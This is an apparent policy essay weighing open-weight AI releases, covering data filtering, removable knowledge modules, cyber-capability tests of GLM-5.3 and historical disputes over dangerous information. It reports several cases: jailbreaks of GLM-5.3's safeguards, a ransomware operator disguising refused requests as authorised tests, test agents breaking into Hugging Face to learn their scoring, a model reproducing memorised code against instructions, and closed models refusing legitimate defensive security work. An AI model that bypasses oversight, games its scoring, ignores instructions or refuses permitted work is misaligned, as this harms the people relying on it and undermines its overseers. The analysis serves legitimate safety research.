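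Comparing test scores also doesn't measure uplift, because two models with the same score might differ in how easy they are to run or how often they mislead a beginner. The company that wanted to publish the model also chose the tests and judged the results, although it brought in SecureBio for some of them.

Wallace and colleagues also warn that small marginal risks can add up over a series of releases. They think it possible that even small open-weight models will eventually reach the High threshold. At that point, the existence of another open model that is nearly as good would be a reason to regret the earlier releases as well as to permit the next one.

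In cybersecurity, the altered gpt-oss performed no better than o3 on any test. The hardest tests required a model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, and every model failed all of them without hints. These tests measured what models could do alone, so they don't show how much a model would help a human attacker, and they are a poor guide to current danger. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that by the first half of 2026, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the public because of cybersecurity concerns.

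Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The gpt-oss study illustrates his point. A strong result would have given OpenAI a clear reason not to release the model, but the weak result left open whether someone with better data or more time could make the model more dangerous than OpenAI's researchers had.

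### Filtering the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to reveal dangerous information it has learned. Developers can instead remove documents containing that information before training, so that the model never learns it. A user would then have to teach the model the missing material to defeat the safeguard.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. An automated search for suspicious terms cleared about 92% of the training documents and flagged the rest. In one version, a small language model then examined the flagged documents and restored those that looked harmless. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document. They trained several models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered collections and compared them.

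The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities on standard tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of weapons-related biology. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much text as safeguards added after training could withstand.

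O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 300 million tokens a large amount in absolute terms, since anyone able to do a short training run could probably do a longer one. They think an attacker would struggle most to find good material. Other researchers had spent over $200,000 assembling the relatively harmless documents and test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used as a stand-in.

A filtered model could still usually answer a question if the user gave it a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard after training reduced this problem, but no defence the researchers tried withstood the strongest combination of attacks. They point out that a person who can find the right paper might not need the model. This is less reassuring for models that can reason from a paper to a working method than for models that only look things up.

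The models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and their makers did not try to match the best models of that size. It is also unclear how well the method transfers. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology collections. Yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved the biology data. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filtering matter a great deal. They read the evidence as showing that removing an entire field of science works better than removing a narrow topic or trying to prevent a general habit such as writing abusive text.

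Filtering a field out of a model's training data also removes the model's ability to help with beneficial work in that field, and tests of unrelated abilities don't measure that loss. For example, the same virology that could be misused could also help someone develop a vaccine.

### Removable modules

Developers could avoid this loss by training two models, one with virology and one without, and giving the first only to people with a good reason to use it. But training a leading model is so expensive that few would want to do it several times.

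In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a study by the companies AE Studio and Anthropic, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) aim to get the same result from one training run. They add several small modules to an ordinary network, one for each sensitive subject, such as virology. The virology module learns from every virology paper in the training data, while the shared part of the network learns from only some of them. Virology knowledge therefore collects in that module. If the developer deletes it, the model loses most of its virology knowledge and keeps its other knowledge.

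In their main experiment, the researchers made separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The modular model was about as good as separately filtered models at keeping the wanted abilities and losing the others. Filtering took five times as much computing because it required five models. Deleting a module was also harder to reverse than using a method that tries to erase knowledge after training.

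The researchers measured the performance lost to modularity by how far through training an ordinary model reached the same level. In an early experiment with children's stories, the modular model's general ability matched that of an ordinary model 94% of the way through training, compared with 96% for separately filtered models. When the researchers increased the number of removable topics from four to as many as 20, the figure stayed at about 88%. The loss is modest, but a company competing to have the best model might not accept it.

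Modules also help when developers can't label everything. The researchers hid the labels on half of the training data, as might happen with a huge collection of web pages. On the subjects they wanted to remove, filtered models still performed as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, because much of the unwanted material had stayed in their training data. The modular model performed as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. That is still far from zero, partly because a small model learns mostly general features of language, which help it with every subject. The gap between removed and retained subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million parameters to 5 billion.

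Nobody has shown that the trend continues in the much larger models that raise the most concern. Roland and colleagues ran each of their two largest sizes only once. They measured how well the models predict text, not whether the models can help someone do a task, and did not test whether the separation survives the training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Their attempt to restore the deleted knowledge was also mild, using about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect that an attacker with much more data could recover some of that knowledge.

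Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights and keep the complete model on its own computers for approved users. Dario Amodei mentions the work in Anthropic's statement on open-weight models as a possibly promising way to make such models safer.

### What a partial release would be worth

If either method worked at full scale, a utilitarian would no longer have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In the earlier invented example, publishing the complete model adds 27,400 years of healthy life but carries some chance of an attack that destroys 40 million. Suppose that removing the dangerous knowledge reduces the benefit by 5% and the risk by 90%. The table gives the expected gain or loss in years of healthy life.

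| Policy | Attack chance 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the complete model | +27,000 | +23,400 | −12,600 | −372,600 |
| Publish it without the dangerous knowledge | +25,990 | +25,630 | +22,030 | −13,970 |
| Publish nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these figures, the partial release is best whenever the chance of an attack with the complete model is between about 1 in 26,000 and 1 in 154. Two people whose estimates of that chance differ by a factor of a hundred could therefore still agree on what to publish. If partial release were not an option, the decision would depend on whether the chance was above or below the earlier threshold of 1 in 1,460.

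The removal also has to work. If it prevented only 20% of the risk, then at a chance of 1 in 1,000, the partial release would bring an expected loss of about 6,000 years, and a developer who trusted the removal would have done better to publish nothing. A method that fails against determined attackers could therefore do harm if developers trust it and publish models they would otherwise have kept closed.

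A partial release also achieves little if an equally capable open model already covers the missing subject. An attacker would use that model, and the deletion would mainly inconvenience honest users.

Developers would have to decide which subjects to remove, and the methods could remove unwelcome subjects as well as dangerous ones. A government that could require developers to delete virology might also ask them to delete the history of a massacre. Librarians' experience with censors is a reason to keep any list of forbidden subjects short and public, so that outsiders can challenge it.

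Some abilities may also be too closely connected to separate. Roland and colleagues expect any method of this kind to have this problem, and Casper and colleagues treat cybersecurity as an open question. A virologist who needs the deleted knowledge could apply for access to the complete model. But someone who repairs free software needs to find the same flaws an attacker would exploit, and many such people are volunteers with no institution to vouch for them. Removing the cybersecurity module might hinder the defenders whom supporters of open weights most want to help.

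## What released open-weight models have done so far

Volunteers who repair software and criminals who attack it can already download capable open-weight models, so some claims about the models' benefits and harms can be checked against experience. The evidence on benefits is mainly prices and individual cases. The evidence on harms includes many tests of what models can do but few investigations of real attacks.

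### Cost, control and competition

The UK government's AI Security Institute describes several practical benefits of open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. People can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending data to its developer. They can adapt it to a particular task, pay only for the computing, and build on it without worrying that a provider will change or withdraw it.

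AISI also compared pairs of models on the cost of cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in June 2026, cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. V4-Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so the true costs may differ.

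A utilitarian shouldn't count the whole saving as a gain, because some of it is profit that Anthropic would otherwise have earned. The gain in welfare comes from using less computing and from work that people couldn't have afforded before, though attackers also pay the lower price.

Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that businesses and researchers like open-weight models because they can train them for specific tasks and keep private data on systems they control. Hedlin also writes that Chinese open-weight models are spreading in other countries. It is hard to estimate how much this adoption has improved welfare. Download counts are a poor measure, since one company may download a model once and serve thousands of customers, while a hobbyist may download ten and use none.

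Competition from open models can also benefit people who use only closed ones, if it lowers prices. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that capable open models undermine the business of the leading American AI companies. It repeats an unnamed source's claim that these companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration for a ban every three to five months. If so, the companies may feel some pressure from open models, though they may also be worried about safety.

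### Use in safety research

Researchers with a model's weights can examine its internal workings and retrain it, which customers of a closed model mostly cannot do. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on this access for some of its work.

In 2025, AI safety researchers disagreed online about how much outside safety research depends on publishing the largest models. One had argued that such research was a major reason to tolerate open-weight models, even those that could help amateurs make biological weapons. A critic replied that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's large V3 and R1 models and mostly worked with much smaller ones of 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. Others answered that people did use a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and that researchers would use larger models as the tools for handling them improved. Even researchers on this side of the argument saw a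 substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter.

If the critic was right, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing small models and keeping their most capable ones closed. The critic added that removing virology from a small model's training data would cost a developer less, because few customers would leave over it.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own small filtered models, and Roland and colleagues trained their own small modular ones, so neither team needed the published weights of a leading model. But outside researchers have also studied a large open model closely. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and told it not to reproduce code from memory. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model repeatedly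 reproduced code anyway and used it to reach correct answers.

That finding is useful to anyone who deploys the model. But Irregular has seen models use memorised code in closed systems too, so this kind of test does not always require published weights. Some research on open models also studies dangers that their release created, and would have been less valuable if the models had not been released.

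### The break-in at Hugging Face

Keeping weights private doesn't prevent a developer's own mistakes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Anthropic and independent researchers also disclosed cases of agents escaping from tests and hacking outside systems that summer, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

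Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames such incidents on faulty test environments and argues that companies could have prevented them by following years-old security standards. If so, companies can remove some of the dangers of closed development. Until they do, a utilitarian has to compare open release with closed development as companies actually practise it.

The break-in was also a case in which defenders needed an open model. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself because closed models failed to help. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also refused security requests from the writer's own team. Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker for weaknesses.

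Because a program's owner and an intruder look for the same flaws, strict safeguards block some defenders. Providers can reduce the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, but this helps less when the organisation under attack hasn't applied. The two cases show that such refusals happen, but not how often they happen or how often attackers also benefited from having GLM-5.2.

### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's report

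Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and at first gave it only to selected partners. The company had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

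This was a brief defender-first release, as Z.ai had published the weights by September. Even a one-month window would give the selected defenders only about an 18% chance of deploying their protection in time, according to Commey's formula with his baseline rates.

GLM-5.3 was useful for defence. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 vulnerabilities of medium to high severity and some that were about 40 years old. But Z.ai found them before it published the weights, so they are evidence of the model's value, not of any benefit from releasing it openly.

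On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish without human help. The company gave it only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the two models as close.

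In simulated attacks, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques did not work against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers judged that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased what malicious people can do, but acknowledged that it could also help defenders.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions because Z.ai gives away a competing model. The comparison of safeguards also provides little information about skilled attackers, who can remove an open model's refusal training anyway. It is more informative about people with little skill or patience, whose misuse mattered a great deal in Commey's calculations.

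Other testers have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is unusually capable. Fasano and colleagues note that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on 17 September. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Governments have their own interests, especially when the developer is Chinese, but neither of these was selling a rival model.

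Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks that required a series of dependent steps. Pogorelec reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Remembering code from training helped the model in about 80% of the successful attempts they reviewed, so the test may overstate how well it finds flaws in unfamiliar software.

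### The Firefox experiment

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on software in current use. When Mozilla repairs a flaw in its Firefox browser, the repair appears in public code before the update reaches users. An attacker can work out the flaw from the repair and attack people who don't have the update yet. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call this interval the patch gap.

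The researchers gave GLM-5.3 information about a particular version of Firefox and access to the public code changes made since. The model had to identify which changes fixed security flaws, choose useful flaws and combine them into an attack. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026) reports that it succeeded against all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. Ament and colleagues put the cost at about $1,000 of computing. Anyone who opened the attacker's web page would have exposed the files on their computer, even without clicking anything.

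In each case the model also rediscovered an unpublished flaw, which let the attack escape the part of the browser meant to contain it. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October release. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed, although a better model might succeed.

The experiment is stronger evidence of danger than a test score because the target was real and had about 200 million users, but it wasn't an observed crime. Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would also have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. The research also led Mozilla to fix a flaw that somebody else might have found first.

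### Misuse outside the laboratory

In October 2026, the security company SOCRadar described files that a Russian-speaking ransomware operator had left exposed on a server. The operator worked with affiliates of two groups, INC and The Gentlemen, and the campaign targeted an estimated 62 organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026). A person wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, while an AI agent carried out the intrusion. When a model refused, the operator rewrote the request to look like part of an authorised security test.

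The exposed files recorded 8,257 messages in 133 sessions, but they don't establish that open weights made the attacks possible. The operator used commercial models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. A provider in that position could in principle have noticed the activity and cut off access. SOCRadar also found that reused passwords increased the damage more than any other factor. In one case, a single password opened a victim's servers, backups and security systems, and an attacker might have been able to use it that way without AI.

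That same month brought so many serious vulnerabilities and attacks that people called it "Black October". Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, describes incidents ranging from a decade-old flaw in the programming language PHP to AI agents that departed from their instructions, and concludes that AI had given attackers an advantage. The timing is consistent with harm from GLM-5.3, but closed models had improved too. A rise in reported vulnerabilities can also be a good sign, since many reports come from people fixing the software.

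Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, had argued a few weeks earlier that the fears were exaggerated. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert answered that GLM-5.3 was about as capable and its weights had been public for over a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more incidents, but thought they would look like an acceleration rather than a new level of danger. After the events of October he largely stood by this view, though he admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

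Lambert was right to treat the warnings as predictions that experience could refute. But a month is a short test, and GLM-5.3 may not be equivalent to Mythos Preview. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so those would be the best models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If this estimate is right, a quiet September is weaker evidence of what a leaked Mythos would have done in April.

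### How far open models trail closed ones

For its July estimate of the lag, AISI matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it and compared their release dates. Each model attempted 70 short tasks five times each. The tasks ranged from ones suitable for a technically minded beginner to ones requiring ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

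AISI also tested how much of a full attack the models could complete in simulated networks. One simulation had 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. In similar tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

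The estimate of four to seven months is better supported for short tasks than for long attacks, because AISI had fewer simulations of long attacks. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-protected company. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not try to get the best performance from them. Its results apply only to cybersecurity.

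Other testers have reached broadly similar figures. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be close to Opus 4.6 in cyber abilities, but nearer to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old, in general abilities. Two private companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, rated GLM-5.2 level with leading American models on their own security tests, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But CAISI's full assessment found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. The size of the lag depends partly on which abilities a tester measures.

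### What a delay is worth

Opponents of restriction often say that it only delays dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, the evidence supports the narrower claim that one company can't delay them for long. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, delaying a permanent stream of harm by four months removes about 11% of its discounted total, and a seven-month delay removes about 18%. Commey's baseline favours safeguarded open weights over controlled access if adversaries find substitutes above a certain rate. If they waited four to seven months on average for a substitute, they would be finding them at five to nine times that rate.

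But the benefit of the delay can exceed these percentages if defenders use it to remove flaws permanently. A lag of four to seven months is 17 to 30 weeks, close to the 24-week head start that kept attacks from becoming more frequent in Landolt and colleagues' simulation. If open models stay that far behind, defenders with access to the newest closed models also keep their advantage instead of losing it after one release.

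The Firefox experiment complicates this, because a defender who publishes a repair may also show attackers what to exploit. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days, whereas Landolt and colleagues assumed that users take about nine weeks to install a patch. A head start is therefore much more useful to a company that can update its own servers overnight than to one whose customers have to install updates themselves. Epoch AI recommends that software makers shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it.

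Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months partly because Z.ai, DeepSeek and others keep releasing their weights. If they all stopped, an attacker would have to steal a model, build one or get round a closed model's safeguards, which might take much longer. The lag is therefore good evidence of what a single developer gains by withholding its weights, but not of what a rule binding every developer would achieve.

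### Distillation as a route to substitutes

Competitors can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training their own model on its outputs. This is called distillation. Axios reports that researchers at Graphistry suspected Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 this way, using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

If distillation explains most of the progress of open models, restricting access to closed models would make open ones lag further behind, but it would also deprive honest customers of the closed models. Distillation is probably only part of the explanation, since Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 directly on security tasks, and Lawfare reports that OpenAI's Dean Ball did not think distillation could explain the performance of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

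The quality of distilled copies is also disputed. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models distilled without authorisation do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of the earlier GLM-5.1. As copies improve, a developer does less to protect the public by keeping only its weights secret.

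### Unreported harm and missing comparisons

Victims of cyberattacks often keep quiet, and investigators can't always tell which tools an attacker used. Misuse of open-weight models is even harder to trace, because private use leaves no record with a provider. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe warns that attackers can use such models to look for unknown flaws "in the shadows". The provider of a closed model can search its records for misuse and publish what it finds. A count of known cases may therefore make closed models look more dangerous than open ones even if the opposite is true.

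If a release raised the number of serious attacks from 500 to 550 a month, and one in ten became public, the public count would rise from 50 to 55. Chance alone would typically move that count up or down by about seven, so an observer could easily miss the 50 extra attacks.

The benefits are just as easy to miss. Journalists don't report it when a clinic keeps its records in the building or a programmer fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it. A few dramatic attacks could seem to outweigh millions of small gains that nobody has added up, or a few success stories could distract from attacks that nobody has traced.

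Experience is least informative about rare catastrophes. Suppose someone thinks the chance that a release enables one is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. After 20 releases without a catastrophe, their probability for the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 49.5%. Without other evidence, it would take about 4,400 equally dangerous releases, none enabling a catastrophe, to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1 in 1,460, the threshold in the earlier example.

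Cyberattacks are frequent enough for researchers to learn something from the record within a few years, particularly if victims report them and investigators identify the models involved. But even with a complete record, estimating the effect of publishing the weights would require researchers to work out how many of the same attacks and repairs would have happened anyway, using closed models, older open ones or no AI.

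## Past cases of dangerous information released or withheld

Open-weight models that are good at hacking have been public for only a few months, too short a time to learn much about rare harms. Historians, auditors and journalists have had longer to find out what followed older disputes over dangerous information. Their accounts bear on two claims in the library argument. The first is that any one item adds little harm, partly because people could get the same information elsewhere. The second is that people with the power to restrict access make mistakes and abuse it.

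### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing American magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and little scientific training, and had worked from public sources and conversations with physicists and former laboratory staff. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, Morland thought official secrecy led citizens to leave decisions about nuclear weapons to experts, and he hoped revealing the secret would strengthen opposition to them.

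The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were secret by law and offered to help rewrite them. When the editors refused, the government went to court.

Both sides argued partly from consequences. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said publication would benefit the country by showing that its security did not depend on secrecy. The Secretaries of State and Defense said publication would help more countries get hydrogen bombs. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building such a bomb takes a large industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought the article might let a medium-sized country build one sooner by helping it avoid some dead ends.

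Warren temporarily banned publication of the technical passages because of what he called a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly letting it publish might help bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could undo. He also thought the ban would do the public little harm, since people could debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build the bomb. As far as he knew, no American court had ever stopped a publication in this way.

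This is the expected-value argument for caution about irreversible decisions, but Warren never estimated how much the article would raise the chance of a nuclear war. The expected loss depends on that increase as well as on the number of people a war would kill. Suppose a war would kill a billion people. If the article raised the probability of war by one in a billion, the expected loss would be one life. If it raised the probability by one in a million, the expected loss would be a thousand lives.

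Much of the case was about whether the information was available elsewhere. The magazine's lawyers argued that it was already public and that other countries had it or could get it. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the main design concepts did not appear in the public literature. Warren agreed, and added that even where the facts were public, it had taken skill to recognise the relevant ones and put them together. A language model can find and combine relevant facts for its user.

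Warren also argued that the knowledge could not be as easy to get as the magazine claimed, noting that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. This is weak evidence, because a shortage of materials and money would have kept the number low even if everybody had known the design.

While the ban was in force, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report with detailed information about hydrogen bombs on a library shelf at Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were designed. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Congress's auditors investigated, and GAO's *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979) describes a programme that declassified nearly 1.5 million documents between 1971 and 1976. Managers took short cuts, and some reviewers did not understand what they were reviewing. One very sensitive document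 was available to the public at Los Alamos from July 1975 until May 1979, and nobody kept a record of who read or copied it. *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979) reports that about 6% of the documents in one group that officials rechecked had been wrongly declassified.

Warren refused to lift the ban, reasoning that a clerical error did not put the report in the public domain. That may be sound law, but someone weighing consequences would care who could have read the report, whether or not officials had meant to release it.

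The government's case also revealed information. A group of government scientists complained that officials' court filings confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct, which nobody could have learned from public sources. In September another newspaper published a different account of the secret, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November 1979, about seven months after Warren's ruling.

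Wellerstein writes that, with the possible exception of Israel, no other country developed hydrogen bombs during the rest of the Cold War. He concludes that information had not been the main obstacle, since a country also needed materials, trained people, experience with ordinary atomic bombs and an extensive nuclear industry. The Wisconsin Project's *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case* makes a similar point about simpler weapons. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's smuggling network provided Libya with a workable bomb design, but the equipment it sold for making nuclear material was more important, because making that material had taken 80 to 90% of the effort in the Manhattan Project.

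The history therefore supports the claim that publishing the article added little harm, because building a nuclear weapon also takes expensive and conspicuous equipment, such as a uranium enrichment plant. This reasoning does not carry over easily to biology or hacking, where an attacker needs no equipment as expensive and conspicuous.

Some effects are still unknown, because a foreign programme could have used the article or the Los Alamos report and then failed or stopped for other reasons. The benefits are disputed too. Morland believed the article contributed to a wave of anti-nuclear activism, but a former official of the US arms control agency thought it increased neither public scrutiny nor pressure for arms control. Wellerstein says the journalists were bored at the press conference where Morland revealed the secret.

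Officials later gained wider powers over nuclear information. Sandra Milevski, in the *Library Trends* issue that Woodward edited, explains that in 1981 Congress let the Secretary of Energy stop the spread of even unclassified nuclear information if it could harm defence or public safety. In 1982 President Reagan removed the requirement that officials identify a specific danger before classifying a document. Controls also spread to scientific meetings, and in 1980 the American Vacuum Society had to withdraw invitations to foreign scientists. Milevski says the fear of losing technology to the Soviet Union was genuine, and that people disagreed more about how far the controls went than about the need for them. She does not blame the hydrogen bomb case for the controls.

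### The water-supply disc

A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government had libraries destroy a CD-ROM about the sources of the country's drinking water. The Geological Survey had published it in 1999, and 335 of the 1,310 libraries that received federal publications for public use held a copy. According to the Government Printing Office's *Statement on Request to Withdraw USGS Source-Water CD-ROM from Depository Libraries* (2002), the Survey asked for the destruction on 5 October. The official in charge of the library programme, who by law could not refuse an agency's request, passed it on to the libraries a week later.

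The Survey's spokesman, Butch Kinerney, admitted that there were "a thousand legitimate uses for that data" (The Badger Herald, 2002), but said the disc would also guide someone who wanted to poison the water. The Survey would still give the information to people who could prove they needed it, and it hoped to reissue the disc.

This request tested whether librarians would destroy a publication that they believed the public should have, whereas Robert Hauptman's bomb question had tested whether they would help a suspicious reader. The University of Maryland's library destroyed its copy and said it would obey future requests, because federal publications in its collection remained federal property. Karen Williams, a librarian at the University of Arizona, also complied, but was uncomfortable and said she would ask the university's lawyers next time whether she had to. The profession objected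 more loudly than individual libraries did. College & Research Libraries News' *Washington Hotline* called the government's new restrictions one of the hottest issues at the American Library Association's 2002 winter meeting.

Some critics objected specifically to destroying the disc. One asked on the Politech mailing list whether anyone had told the Survey that libraries could instead take it off the shelves and hold it until further notice. That would have kept readers from the disc just as well, and librarians could have put it back if the fear proved exaggerated. Destroying the copies removed that option and added little protection, except against theft from the libraries.

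Afterwards, nobody seemed to want to take responsibility. The same message quoted a newspaper report in which Kinerney said that his agency had never asked libraries to destroy the disc, but the Government Printing Office's statement quotes the Survey's letter making that request.

RAND, a research institute, later studied how useful such information would be to attackers. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) recommends asking whether the information would help an attacker, whether other sources provide it, and whether withholding it would harm honest users more than it would improve security. A utilitarian would ask nearly the same questions about releasing a model. RAND's *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* reports that, of 629 federal datasets that seemed likely to describe important sites, fewer than 6%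 looked potentially useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% were both useful and unavailable elsewhere.

These findings support the claim about substitutes for most datasets, but even 1% of 629 is about six datasets. The water disc might have been one of these exceptions because it covered the whole country's large surface-water supplies, so the findings are not evidence that destroying it was needless. The absence of a known attack on those supplies is weak evidence either way. It could mean that destroying the disc helped, that nobody planned such an attack, or that poisoning a reservoir is harder than officials feared.

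In July 2004 the Justice Department asked that libraries destroy several of its publications, mostly about asset forfeiture, in which the government seizes property connected with crime. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Department of Justice Rescinds Order for Libraries to Destroy Documents* (2004) quotes the department's explanation that its staff did not consider the materials appropriate for outsiders. The American Library Association requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the department soon withdrew the order.

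Both requests used the same procedure, but the later one had no apparent connection to terrorism and concerned a government power that citizens have good reason to watch. This is evidence that officials abuse the power to restrict information. It is weaker evidence that the water disc set a precedent, because agencies could recall publications long before 2001.

### Research on bird flu

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely passes between people, but it had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections. The true death rate was probably lower, because doctors miss mild cases. Even so, a strain that spread easily among people could have killed millions.

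The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 a board of scientists that advises the US government on biosecurity made a non-binding recommendation that the journals print the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board feared that a terrorist or a careless laboratory would recreate the virus. Supporters of full publication answered that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and to prepare vaccines.

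Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board reviewed revised versions in March and reversed its position, supporting publication unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government, which had insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his paper abroad, granted one in April. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

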